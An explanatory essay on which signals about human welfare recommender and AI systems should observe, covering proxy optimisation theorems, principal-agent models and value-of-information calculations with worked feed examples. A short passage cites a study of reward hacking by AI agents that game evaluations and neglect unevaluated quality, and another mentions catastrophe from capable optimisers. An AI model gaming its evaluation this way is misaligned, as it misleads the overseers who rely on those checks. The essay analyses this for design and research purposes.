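# Deciding what an AI system should be able to observe about human welfare

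## What does it mean for an AI system to observe human welfare?

Human welfare is how well people's lives go, by whatever account of well-being one adopts. An AI system observes welfare when the system, or the people who run it, receive information about it and can act on that information. Most systems receive little such information. A recommender system, the software that picks which videos, posts or songs each person sees, gets a detailed record of what people do on a platform but almost nothing about the rest of their day. Designers can add to that record, though doing so has drawbacks. Decision theory offers a way to quantify the value of an addition, and engineers have algorithms for choosing among many possible physical sensors.

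A video feed might log watch time to the second and rank videos by how long they are likely to keep people watching. If someone who meant to stop at eleven watches until two, the system counts the three extra hours as a success and has no record of the bad morning that follows.

The people behind a feed may know more than its log contains. OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024) quotes internal documents in which TikTok acknowledged that "compulsive usage also interferes with essential personal responsibilities like sufficient sleep". TikTok could not have learned this from a total of seconds watched. The company built a tool that prompts people after 60 minutes a day by default, but according to the same documents it judged the tool by whether it was "improving public trust", which doesn't show whether anyone went to bed earlier. NPR (2024) reported that TikTok's spokesman said the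 material "cherry-picks misleading quotes" and takes outdated documents out of context.

A system's logs sometimes already contain usable hints about users' welfare. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) faults the company's risk assessment for disregarding how long minors spend on the app at night and how often users open it. If this preliminary finding stands, the company failed more by ignoring data than by not collecting it, since a platform that times every view almost certainly also records the hour.

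Night-time use still only hints at how someone sleeps, since some people work shifts and others watch videos because they can't sleep. Two studies needed a second instrument, besides the phone, to observe sleep. Decorte, Poels and colleagues (2026), in *Sleep and smartphone use*, call the evidence that phones disrupt sleep limited and inconsistent, so they collected iPhone and Apple Watch data from 68 people over 14 days. Breare, McAlpine and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond self-report*, put accelerometers on 62 university students, also for 14 days, and took social media use from their phones.

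### Attributes, signals and proxies

An attribute is something that matters to people and that the system's actions can change, such as sleep, privacy or the diversity of what they read. A signal is any data that carry information about an attribute. A proxy objective is the measurable goal that designers give a system in place of everything people care about. A side effect is a change in an attribute that the objective leaves out. In the video feed, sleep is an attribute, the hour of the last view is a signal, predicted watch time is the proxy objective and lost sleep is a side effect.

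*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives these ideas a mathematical form. It describes the state of the world as a list of *L* attributes, each a number, and a person's utility *U* rises with every one of them. The designer gives the system a proxy utility that depends on only *J* of the attributes, with *J* < *L*. The paper's example is a content recommender with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. This limit represents limited attention and screen space, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. Ad revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity take some effort to measure, and community well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers include only ad revenue and engagement quality in the proxy,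 and optimising it hard eventually lowers total utility.

In the model, the *J* attributes included in the objective enter at their true values, which makes the designer's task easier than it is in practice. A real system has only signals, which are evidence about welfare rather than welfare itself.

Evidence here has its ordinary probabilistic meaning. Suppose, with invented figures, that a user loses sleep on one night in five, and that the app is open after 1 a.m. on 60% of those nights and on 10% of the others. When the app is open that late, the chance of lost sleep is 0.2 × 0.6 / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1), or 60%, up from 20%. A reading that occurred equally often on nights with and without lost sleep would leave the chance at 20%, however precisely the system logged it.

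Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, used data from millions of Twitter users to build a system that infers whether people value the posts they see. People reply to posts that make them angry and click on things to find out what they are, so the researchers treated the value of a post to its reader as an unobserved yes-or-no variable *V*. They estimated P(*V* = 1 | behaviours), the probability that the reader valued the post given everything the reader did with it. Nothing in the logs is labelled "value", so they had to assume what one behaviour meant. They chose pressing the "See less often" button as this anchor, assuming that someone who presses it almost certainly did not value the post. Using that anchor, some assumptions about which behaviours depend on which, and a rough comparison of random with algorithmic recommendations, the model ranked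 retweets as stronger evidence of value than replies, and replies as stronger evidence than clicks. A different anchor would have given "value" a somewhat different meaning, and the designer has to choose one however much data there is.

### Four uses of a signal

A system may maximise a signal (a target), act on it without maximising it (an input) or be required to keep it within a limit (a constraint). Alternatively, only the system's overseers may receive the signal (an audit signal).

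Spotify's rules for product experiments contain a clear target and a clear constraint. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes an experiment in which the target is to raise the minutes of music people play, and the constraint is a "guardrail" that podcast minutes must not fall by more than a set margin. The time of day is an ordinary input, which many recommenders use to choose what to show. An audit signal could come from volunteers who wear sleep trackers, with their readings going to a review team and never to the ranking software.

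The constraint can be strict or weak. Spotify's guardrail test requires the team to show that the loss is smaller than the margin, while its "deterioration" test raises an alarm only if the data show that the metric got worse. The difference matters a good deal for welfare because welfare is so noisy. With a noisy signal and few users, the guardrail test blocks harmless changes and the deterioration test lets harmful ones through.

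Whether the system should observe something therefore depends on which of the four uses is meant. A nightly sleep reading from a wristband is one example.

Recorded sleep is a poor target for a feed to optimise. A feed could raise recorded sleep by being dull at ten in the evening, or all the time, and it would be optimising only for the minority of users who own a sleep-tracking wristband.

When a video feed takes a reading of users' sleep as an input, the effect on their welfare depends on what the feed maximises. If the objective is watch time, the ranking model may pick up and exploit a pattern in which tired people are slow to put the phone down. If the designers use the reading only to switch off autoplay for people who are short of sleep, it may do some good.

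The constraint is reasonable, but testing it takes many volunteers. Suppose sleep varies from person to person with a standard deviation of about an hour. A team needs roughly 450 volunteers on each version to show that a new version reduces sleep by less than ten minutes a night, with a 5% risk of passing a change that reduces it by the full ten minutes and an 80% chance of passing a harmless one. That is several times the size of either sleep study above.

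Auditing is the easiest use to justify, because it needs only a modest panel of consenting people and gives the ranking software no readings to exploit. But nothing improves until a person reads the results and acts on them.

These uses can be hard to separate in practice, because a platform optimises at more than one level. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. It distinguishes company-wide goals, goals that teams measure over 6 to 12 months against a holdout group (users kept on an older version of the product), the metrics that decide whether a feature launches, and the terms in the ranking formula. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar point about a single measured concept such as clickbait. Engineers can add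 it to the training objective, track it when deciding on launches, or use it to remove or re-rank items as the feed serves them. So a sleep survey that is never used in the ranking code can still become a target if managers keep launching features that improve its results.

### Kinds of signal

Seven kinds cover most of what a designer can collect.

| Kind | Example in a video feed | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
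|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Seconds watched, hour of the last view | What every user did, at once | Whether they were glad of it, or what happened off the platform |
| Item-level survey | "Was this video worth your time?" | A judgement of one video | The effect of the fortieth video in a row |
| User-level survey | "Did you stay up later than you meant to this week?" | Experiences that no single video explains | Which video or feature caused them |
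| User control | A bedtime limit that the user sets | A fairly considered wish | The wishes of people who never open the settings |
| Complaint | A report against a video or an account | Harm that people notice and blame on the platform | Slow harm, or harm people blame on themselves |
| Classifier | A clickbait score for each video | How common a type of content is | How a particular viewer takes it |
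| Physical sensor | A sleep tracker | Something close to the attribute itself | Why the night was short |

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems (2022)*, a synthesis by academics and platform practitioners, reports that behaviour provides many orders of magnitude more data than surveys or human labelling can. But the same behaviour can mean different things in different people. If older users read more slowly, for example, time spent on a page will overstate how satisfied they are. Behavioural data also over-represents the small share of users who, as Cunningham and colleagues note, produce most of the clicks and comments.

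Survey data is sparse because a platform can only ask users so often, but choosing whom to ask at random removes some of the bias. Surveys can also distinguish between reasons for a click. Someone who "likes" a picture of a singer at an awards show may care about the singer, the show or the dress.

Controls and complaints provide information only about the people who use them. Most platforms at the workshop reported that no more than a few percent of users touch any control beyond the follow button. Those who do are often sincere, though some people report posts as a tactic, to push down a rival or a cause they dislike. It is hard to tell what it means when someone uses neither controls nor complaints, since few people who sleep badly, for example, will file a report about it.

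Classifiers are models that score content, usually after training on examples that people have labelled. They can cover a whole catalogue, but they miss context. A harassment classifier scores the words of a message, but how the recipient experiences the message also depends on who sent it and what else is going on in the recipient's life. Similarly, a diet video is harmless to most viewers but may be bad for someone with an eating disorder, and a score based on the video alone can't reflect that difference.

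Surveys are a form of elicitation, which means getting information by asking people. Logs, classifiers and sensors are forms of instrumentation, which means building a way to measure something without asking. Controls and complaints fall in between, because the designer builds a button but users decide whether to press it. Platforms also combine the two approaches by training a model on a few survey answers to predict how everyone else would have replied. The predictions cover as many people as behavioural data does and keep some of the directness of a survey, but they are still guesses. One platform at the workshop put the typical correlation between predicted and actual answers at about 0.2.

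### Where the list of attributes comes from

Which attributes belong on the list depends partly on what one thinks a good life is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts theories of well-being into three families. Hedonists hold that well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that it is getting what one wants. Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people even if they bring no pleasure and people don't want them.

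A hedonist designing the video feed would list enjoyment, boredom and distress. A desire theorist would list whether people got what they wanted, but would then have to decide which wants count. In Derek Parfit's example of addiction, a free drug gives no pleasure but produces a strong desire for more every morning, which the user can always satisfy. If welfare were the sum of satisfied desires, taking the drug would make the user better off. One fix is to give priority to desires about one's life as a whole, so the wish to have stopped at eleven would outrank the wish for the next video. An objective list theorist would add health, friendship and knowledge, whether or not the viewer misses them.

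The choice of theory also affects which signals seem trustworthy. Economists found pleasure and pain hard to measure and harder to compare between people, so they came to treat well-being as the satisfaction of preferences revealed by choices. A designer who treats watch time as a measure of value makes the same assumption and has the same problem with addiction. Still, the three theories' lists of signals overlap a lot, so a designer can often make considerable progress without choosing between them. Sleep, for example, is on all three lists because tired people feel worse, most of them wanted the rest, and health is a good in itself.

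IEEE 7010-2020, a recommended practice for assessing how autonomous and intelligent systems affect human well-being, offers a ready-made list of well-being domains. IEEE (2020), an engineering body, published it in May 2020 and lists it as an active standard. Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues (2020), who helped write the standard, give its twelve domains in *IEEE 7010*: affect, community, culture, education, economy, environment, human settlements, health, government, psychological well-being, satisfaction with life, and work. The list is deliberately broad and draws on each family of theories. For example, affect is close to what hedonists value, and education is a typical objective good.

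An organisation that follows the standard first asks users and other affected people what the system might do to them. It then picks indicators from the domains and records where each one comes from and why it was chosen. It collects data from users before and after they start using the system, and from similar people who don't use it. It uses the analysis to improve the system, then repeats the process. For the video feed, sleep would be an indicator in the health domain, and the comparison with non-users would help separate the feed's effect from anything else that made people sleep badly that month.

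Some of the standard's indicators describe whole nations and need adapting before they fit one product. The standard has no separate domain for privacy, although Schiff and colleagues acknowledge that collecting well-being data can intrude on it. It lists twelve domains, each with many possible indicators, but doesn't rank the indicators by their benefit or by the burden of collecting them. A designer has to choose signals, and a use for each, so that the expected benefit to people exceeds that burden, which includes their time and privacy as well as money.

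## What goes wrong when something people care about is not observed?

Failing to observe an attribute can harm people when a system works hard to raise the attributes it does observe and can do so by lowering the others. The omission does no harm by itself. A calculator, for example, doesn't observe how well its users sleep, but it doesn't make their sleep worse. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell built their model to find out when raising only the observed attributes does people more harm than good.

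People's utility *U* depends on all *L* attributes, while the proxy depends on only *J* of them. Both functions increase with every attribute they include. The constraint *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 determines which states *s* of the world are possible. *C* also increases with every attribute, so increasing any attribute uses up some of a shared resource. Each attribute has a lower limit. The system moves through possible states until the proxy is as high as it can go. The model assumes nothing else about how the system gets there, so the results hold for any optimisation method.

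According to Theorem 1, if this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lower limit. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a feed has settled with some diversity left, and diversity is not in the objective. The system could raise its score by reducing diversity slightly and using the freed resource to increase revenue. The proxy is therefore not at its maximum, which means the feed has not settled.

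This argument depends on diversity and revenue competing for the same resource, as they do when a screen has room for a limited number of videos. But some things people care about don't lower the system's score, and some even raise it. A platform that measures only watch time still benefits from preventing app crashes. The first attributes to worry about are those the system can reduce to raise its score, such as sleep, because people who sleep less have more time to watch videos.

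### A worked example

In the paper's example of a recommender with four attributes, utility is the unweighted sum of the attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The paper doesn't specify lower limits for the attributes in this example. Setting them at zero makes the constraint increase with each attribute, because the square of a negative number grows as the number falls.

If the objective is the plain sum of *J* attributes, the system does best by splitting the resource equally among them. Each then ends at 10/√*J*, attributes outside the objective end at zero, and total utility is 10√*J*. Suppose the feed starts chronological, with ad revenue and engagement quality at 2 each, diversity at 6 and community well-being at 7, for a total of 17.

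| Attributes in the objective | Level each one reaches | Total utility | Change from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | −7.0 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 14.1 | −2.9 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 17.3 | +0.3 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 20.0 | +3.0 |

A team that optimises revenue and engagement quality therefore ends up with a worse feed than it started with. Measuring any third attribute turns the loss into a tiny gain.

The loss comes late, though. Suppose the system raises revenue and engagement quality together, using up the spare resource first and then cutting diversity and well-being in proportion. Utility rises from 17 to almost 20, when all four attributes are near 5. It falls back to 17 when revenue and engagement quality reach 6.9 each, and to 14.1 when they reach 7.1. All of the net loss comes in the last 4% of the proxy's rise. In that stretch the system gives up the last of the diversity and well-being and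 gains almost no revenue or engagement quality in return, because cutting an attribute that is already close to zero frees very little resource.

A team that watched only its dashboard would see the metric keep improving, though a little more slowly each month. If the team also ran an occasional well-being survey, it would see a strong early result and might well stop the survey before it became useful.

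### How far utility can fall

Theorem 2 gives two conditions under which optimising any fixed proxy that omits an attribute eventually pushes utility below a given level, however well the designer chose the attributes to include. The first is that, for any level of utility, the states that satisfy the constraint and are at least that good form a compact set, meaning a bounded region that includes its boundary. Changing the world far enough in any direction then leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. This condition tends to hold when each attribute adds less and less utility per unit of resource as it grows. The second condition is that some omitted attribute can fall far enough for utility to drop below the given level.

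The second condition matters a lot in practice. In the feed, only the floor at zero protects people from the three-attribute objective. If well-being could fall to −10, and the fall below zero freed almost no resource, the same objective would end at about 7 instead of 17.3. Some omitted attributes have a natural floor that people can live with. For example, the least diverse feed possible shows one kind of video. Others, such as the health of a viewer with an eating disorder, can fall very low.

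Neth (2026) argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that compactness is the wrong condition. It is too weak to guarantee a loss, since the lower limits may stop the fall before one occurs. It is also too strong, because it excludes every utility function that has a lowest possible value. Every state is at least as good as that value, so the region of acceptable states has no bounds. Yet a proxy can obviously do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

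Neth proposes a replacement called Actual Balance, which compares outcomes with the status quo. It holds if some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today. When it holds, full optimisation leaves people worse off than they are today, because it drives the attribute to its minimum (Theorem 1).

The feed narrowly fails this test because the best state with no well-being is worth 17.3, slightly more than the starting 17. If diversity started at 6.5 instead of 6, the feed would pass, and even an objective that omitted only well-being would leave people worse off. Passing the test is sufficient for a loss but not necessary. The two-attribute objective does harm from either starting point because it drives two attributes to zero.

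I think Actual Balance is the more useful result for a designer, since it suggests what to ask about each thing the system doesn't measure: if this fell as low as it can go, could anything else the product does make up for it? Other features of a music app could perhaps make up for a complete lack of variety, but nothing else a social network does could make up for children being unsafe on it.

### Which attributes to include

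When the proxy can include only *J* attributes, Theorem 3 gives a rule for choosing them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as (∂*U*/∂*s*ᵢ) ÷ (∂*C*/∂*s*ᵢ), the utility gained per unit of resource used on it. The designer should include the *J* attributes with the highest sensitivity and set the proxy equal to true utility with the other attributes held at their current levels. Then, close enough to the starting state, any change that raises the proxy also raises true utility.

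The guarantee assumes that the system is "efficient", meaning that it reduces an omitted attribute only as far as a gain in the proxy requires. Without that assumption, the system could, in the worst case, destroy a lot of well-being for a little revenue, so the safest policy is to switch it off immediately.

In the feed, one more unit of any attribute adds 1 to utility and uses about 2*s*ᵢ of resource. Sensitivity, the utility gained per unit of resource, is therefore about 1/(2*s*ᵢ), so the scarcest attributes rank highest. At the start, sensitivity is 0.25 for revenue and engagement quality, 0.08 for diversity and 0.07 for well-being. If the objective can include only two attributes, the rule selects revenue and engagement quality, the same objective that ends at 14.1.

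This doesn't contradict the rule, which is only valid locally. On the path described above, diversity has fallen to the level of revenue and engagement quality by the time these reach 4.8. After that, diversity is scarcer and should replace one of them, so a team may need to drop a metric because the system has already raised what it measures. By Proposition 4, every round brings an improvement if the designer re-chooses the attributes at regular intervals and the system doesn't change the world too much in between. The guarantee ends only when the top *J* + 1 sensitivities are equal, which in the feed happens at a utility of about 19.95 out of a possible 20.

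The weakness is that someone has to know the sensitivities. Neth points out that this requires measuring true utility and, at least in principle, every attribute, since any of them may enter the objective at some point. A designer who could measure all of this would have little need for a proxy.

This is a strong objection to the theorem as a recipe, but it is weaker against the general idea. The rule needs only a ranking of the attributes, and it needs the ranking only now and then. A platform can't measure every user's well-being every night, which is what a ranking formula would require. It may well be able to survey a few thousand people each quarter and learn that well-being has become the scarce attribute. If well-being can't go into the ranking formula even then, the team at least knows to stop pushing the other metrics. (The paper also considers a system that leaves all omitted attributes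 unchanged, which is a way of handling harms that nobody has listed.)

### Getting the weights right

The figures in the table are for a proxy that weights its attributes correctly. If the weights are wrong, observing everything may not help much. Suppose the objective includes all four attributes but gives revenue three times the weight of each of the others. The feed then ends at 17.3, the same as if the designers had left one attribute out and weighted the other three equally. With ten times the weight on revenue, it ends at 12.8, well below the starting point.

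Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They consider proxies that rise with every attribute people care about but may trade the attributes off at the wrong rates. Maximizing such a proxy always leads to an efficient state, in which no attribute can rise without another falling. But for any efficient state, however bad, some proxy of this kind leads there. In their example, a restaurant system with accurate data on both meals served and customer satisfaction can still end up serving as many meals as possible to customers who are as unhappy as possible. In the feed, the worst efficient state puts everything into one attribute and is worth 10, so an objective that includes all four attributes can do as badly as one that includes only revenue.

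Cross and colleagues prove that such proxies exist but don't estimate how often designers would choose one. Still, measuring an attribute is separate from deciding how much it counts, which requires other information, such as how much revenue or engagement people would give up for a better night's sleep.

A designer can also go wrong by adding to the objective something that people value only as a means. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), a system can wait at a stepping stone or move on to a goal worth a large reward *M*. After reaching the goal, it spends a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the proxy gives as little as *M*/20 for waiting at the stepping stone, the system gets the highest average score by staying there forever. A language app that adds "days in a row" to its objective takes a similar risk, because people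 want the streak to help them learn the language.

### What economists learned from paying people

Economists studied much the same problem decades earlier, with employees instead of software. In their standard model, a principal, such as an employer, can't see how hard an agent, such as an employee, is working, so the principal has to base pay on whatever is visible.

Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, asked when an extra signal improves a contract. Suppose a principal already pays an agent based on an outcome *x*, and could also observe a signal *y*. Under fairly general conditions, *y* can make both better off if and only if it carries information about the agent's effort that *x* doesn't. In one of the paper's examples, a repairman's pay depends on how long a machine runs before it breaks. It helps to learn whether the part that failed was one he looks after, because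 he should be paid more if it wasn't.

In Holmstrom's model, any informative signal has some value, however noisy it is, but only if it costs nothing to obtain and use. Holmstrom notes that the result doesn't show how much a signal is worth, and suggests saving money by checking the signal only after a bad outcome or only at random. Either method could easily be used to audit an AI system.

*The Value of Performance Signals Under Contracting Constraints* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2017) shows that an informative signal can be worthless if the contract can't adjust pay in response to it. If a worker's pay is already at the legal minimum, more evidence of slacking can't lower it. Similarly, data on lost sleep are of little use to a team that has no authority to change the feed.

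*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) extends Holmstrom's one-task model to an agent with several tasks and reaches a less comfortable conclusion. One of its examples is the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests didn't measure. The model supports the critics under specific conditions.

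Suppose the employer can measure the first task without error and can't measure the second at all. The best bonus per unit of measured work is then

bonus = *B*₁ − *d* × *B*₂,

where *B*₁ is the value to the employer of a little more measured work, *B*₂ is the value of a little more unmeasured work, and *d* is how much unmeasured work each extra unit of measured work displaces. With *B*₁ = 3, *B*₂ = 5 and *d* = 0.5, the bonus should be 0.5, far below the 3 that the work is worth. If *d* is 0.8, the bonus should be −1, which means paying people to do less of something useful. But if the two tasks help each other, *d* is negative, and the bonus should be larger than 3.

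The formula already assumes perfect data on the measured task, so better data on that task can't fix the problem. For example, timing every view to the millisecond would not improve diversity. The employer can either find a way to measure the second task or reward the first one less.

When part of a job can't be measured, the best bonus for the measurable part can be zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a builder who is remodelling a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but can't measure care and attention to detail, and the job is worthless without them. On a flat fee, the builder is willing to put in a reasonable amount of effort and doesn't mind how to divide it, so the builder divides it as the owner wishes. If the owner adds a bonus for speed, both kinds of work are still equally tiring, but only work on speed pays extra. The builder then puts all the effort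 into speed, and the job is worth nothing. This extreme result depends on an extreme assumption that the two kinds of effort are perfect substitutes for the builder. But it may explain why home remodelling contracts rarely reward timely completion, while commercial construction contracts often do, since commercial buyers find it easier to specify and check quality.

Two other remedies in the paper suit software rather well. An employer can restrict what the agent does instead of rewarding it, just as a designer can switch off autoplay at midnight without measuring anyone's sleep. An employer can also give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. Similarly, a platform could let an optimiser rank videos but use a fixed rule for night-time notifications.

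A builder on a flat fee still does decent work, because people get some satisfaction from their jobs, but a ranking algorithm with nothing to maximise does nothing useful. For a feed, weaker incentives therefore have to mean something like setting a sensible default, such as chronological order, and limiting how far the optimiser can depart from it.

Chatbots may be more like the builder. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the multitask model to AI agents and assumes that a trained system partly shares its designer's aims. A share *λ* of the system's behaviour follows the evaluation, and the rest follows the true objective. Aspects of quality that nobody evaluates then get too little effort, but not necessarily none. Suppose two aspects matter equally, the designer evaluates only one and gives it the right weight, *λ* is one half, and quality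 rises with the square root of effort. The unevaluated aspect then gets 20% of the effort, when it should get 50%. This outcome is milder than Theorem 1's, and probably more realistic for a system that learned much of its behaviour from human examples.

Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows as agents get more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. If one pair in five matters, an agent with 10 tools has at least 19 aspects of quality to evaluate, and an agent with 50 tools has at least 295. A team that can check 1.5 aspects per tool would cover 79% of them for the first agent and 25% for the second. I'm less convinced by this argument because it counts every aspect equally, though many of the interactions may hardly matter to anyone, and because a single broad check, such as whether the user got what they needed, can catch failures in many aspects.

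### Optimising less

In the feed example, weakening the incentives with a well-timed stop helps more than adding a third attribute to the objective. Utility reaches almost 20 with two attributes and the stop, compared with 17.3 with three attributes and no stop.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about very capable systems with fixed objectives that score outcomes rather than actions. Under the paper's conditions, making such an objective safe for a sufficiently capable system would take an impractically large amount of information about what people want, so a few extra signals would not be enough. Limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount prevents a catastrophe and also produces good outcomes. Cross and colleagues suggest looking at quantilizers, which choose from the best few per cent of options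 instead of always taking the best one.

Optimising hard for a proxy isn't always harmful. According to results summarised in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), a lot depends on whether extreme values are more common in the goal or in the gap between the proxy and the goal. If they are more common in the goal, choosing the highest-scoring options still finds good ones. As they become relatively more common in the gap, harder selection becomes useless and then harmful. Suppose people watch a few videos for far longer than the rest. Ranking by watch time works well if most of these videos are superb, but if most of them score highly because a few people can't stop watching, the top of the feed fills up with those instead. A team could investigate this with fairly little effort by surveying people about the highest-scoring videos rather than a random sample.

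The survey should ask about the goal itself, not just test whether scores still predict the answers. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes a "benign" case in which the correlation between proxy and goal vanishes among the top options while the goal reaches its maximum. If every top video is excellent, small differences in watch time don't show which is better, but nobody is worse off.

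Neth discusses a strategy of optimising the best available proxy until things get worse overall, then stopping to build a better one. To decide when to stop, the designer doesn't need sensitivities or a full list of attributes, only a rough idea of whether people's lives are getting better or worse. Even that can be hard to get, because harm may take months to appear, and a fall in well-being might come from a recession or a hard winter instead of the feed. A holdout group helps separate the feed's effects from outside events, since both groups experience those events, but it helps detect delayed harm only if the platform keeps the group going for long enough.

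## How much is one more signal worth?

A well-being survey costs money and takes up people's time, so a team needs some idea of how much better its decisions would be with one. Holmstrom's result on contracts shows when a signal has any value, but not how much. Statisticians had worked out how to calculate the amount nearly two decades earlier. *Decision frameworks for restoration & adaptation investment*, which applies the method to the Great Barrier Reef, traces it to work by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer at Harvard in 1961. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) takes its definition of value of information from a 1966 paper by Ronald Howard.

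The value of information is the expected utility of the best decision with the signal, minus the expected utility of the best decision without it:

value of information = E[ max E[*U* | *a*, *y*] ] − max E[*U* | *a*]

Here *a* is an action, *y* is what the signal shows, and *U* is utility. Both maxima are over the available actions, and the outer average in the first term is over everything the signal might show. In the first term the decision-maker sees *y* and then picks the best action for it, while in the second they must choose a single action for every possible *y*.

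The value of one more signal can't be negative for a decision-maker who maximises *U* and has the right probabilities, because the decision-maker can always ignore it. The value is zero if the same action is best whatever the signal shows.

### A launch decision

Suppose the team behind the video feed has a new ranking formula. Launching it will gain 2 units of welfare per user if it is harmless and lose 10 if it harms sleep. The team puts the chance of harm at 10%, and not launching is worth 0. The expected gain from launching is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 0.8 units per user, so with no further information the team should launch.

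With perfect information, the team would launch in the 90% of cases where the change is harmless and hold back in the rest. The expected value would be 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, compared with 0.8 without the information, so perfect information is worth 1.8 − 0.8 = 1.0. No study of this change can be worth more than that to the team.

Real surveys are sometimes wrong. The table compares two surveys of a small test group. Both raise an alarm 80% of the time when the change is harmful, but they differ in how often they raise one when it is harmless.

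| Survey | Answer | Chance of this answer | Chance of harm after it | Value of launching after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% false alarms | Alarm | 17% | 47% | −3.6 |
| 10% false alarms | No alarm | 83% | 2.4% | 1.7 |
| 50% false alarms | Alarm | 53% | 15% | 0.2 |
| 50% false alarms | No alarm | 47% | 4.3% | 1.5 |

With the first survey, the team holds back after an alarm and launches otherwise. This is worth 0.83 × 1.71 = 1.42, so the survey is worth 1.42 − 0.8 = 0.62.

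The second survey is worth nothing because the team would launch whatever the result. An alarm is real evidence of harm, but it raises the chance only from 10% to 15%, and launching remains worthwhile until the chance passes one in six (about 17%).

For this decision, the value of any such survey is *s* − 1.8*f*, or zero if that is negative, where *s* is the share of harmful changes it catches and *f* is the share of harmless ones it flags. Lowering *f* by one percentage point is worth nearly twice as much as raising *s* by one point, because harmless changes are nine times as common as harmful ones, while launching a harmful change does only five times as much harm as launching a harmless one does good.

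### Learning about one thing at a time

The team may also be unsure about the size of the gain. Suppose the gain from a harmless change is equally likely to be 1 or 3. The average is still 2, so all the figures above still hold. If the team learned only the size of the gain, it would hold back when the gain was 1, because launching would be worth 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1. It would launch when the gain was 3, for 1.7. The average is 0.85, compared with 0.8 without this knowledge, so knowing the gain is worth 0.05, while knowing about the harm is worth 1.0.

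Learning both is also worth 1.0, because once the team knows the change is harmless, it will launch whether the gain is 1 or 3. A team choosing several signals therefore can't find their combined value by adding up their separate values.

Health economists call the value of removing all uncertainty (1.0 here) the expected value of perfect information. It helps them judge whether any research could be worthwhile. The expected value of partial perfect information is the value of learning one variable exactly (0.05 for the gain), which helps them decide what to research. The expected value of sample information is the value of an imperfect study (0.62 for the better survey), which helps them judge whether a particular study is good enough.

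The example also shows how a team can spend its research budget badly. A very large experiment that measures only engagement can estimate the gain very precisely, but even an exact answer would be worth only 0.05 per user.

### Costs, scale and delay

The team should run the better survey if it costs less than 0.62 per user, measured in the same units as the benefit. Since a survey of a few thousand people can inform a decision that affects millions, the cost per affected user is often tiny.

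Health economists routinely make this adjustment. *Cost-effectiveness of a cardiac output-guided haemodynamic therapy algorithm in high-risk patients*, a study of a way to manage blood flow during surgery, took the number of eligible patients from English hospital statistics. It assumed that patients would benefit for five years and discounted later benefits by 3.5%. For a change to a feed's ranking, the equivalent figure is the number of people who will use the feed before the next change replaces this one.

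A signal is also worth less if it arrives late. Suppose the survey takes a month and the change would be in place for only two months if launched now. Holding the change back until the survey ends gives half of 1.42, or 0.71, which is less than the 0.8 from launching now. The team could do better by launching now and withdrawing the change if the survey raises an alarm. That gives 0.4 in the first month and 0.71 in the second, or 1.11 in total, provided that the harm stops when the change is withdrawn. For harms that last, such as an eating disorder, this plan looks much worse.

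### Can one signal be better for every purpose?

The figure of 0.62 applies to one decision. If one ranking of signals held for all decisions, a platform could buy the best signal and let every team use it. The statistician David Blackwell worked out when such a ranking is possible.

One signal is a garbling of another if someone could produce it from the other by adding random errors, without knowing anything more about the world. The survey with 50% false alarms is a garbling of the one with 10%. A team could suppress 11% of the better survey's alarms at random and add alarms at random to 46% of the cases without one. The result would catch 80% of harm with 50% false alarms, the same as the worse survey.

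By Blackwell's theorem, one signal is at least as good as another for every decision-maker if and only if the second is a garbling of the first. If it is, someone with the first signal can add the errors and then do whatever the owner of the second would have done, so having the first can't leave them worse off. It is harder to prove that if the second signal isn't a garbling of the first, the second is better for some decision. Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) proved this for cases with two possible states of the world, such as "harmful" and "harmless". His *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) gave a new proof of the general result and extended it to signals with infinitely many possible outcomes. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* presents the theorem with worked code.

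For yes-or-no signals about two states, the 1951 paper gives a simple test. The better signal must be at least as alarming when it raises an alarm and at least as reassuring when it doesn't. In many pairs, neither signal passes. Suppose a third survey catches 95% of harm but raises a false alarm in 40% of cases without harm. After an alarm, the chance of harm is 21%, compared with 47% for the survey that catches 80% and has few false alarms. After no alarm, the chance is 0.9%, compared with 2.4%. Neither survey is better by this test, because the third is more reassuring when it raises no alarm but less alarming when it does.

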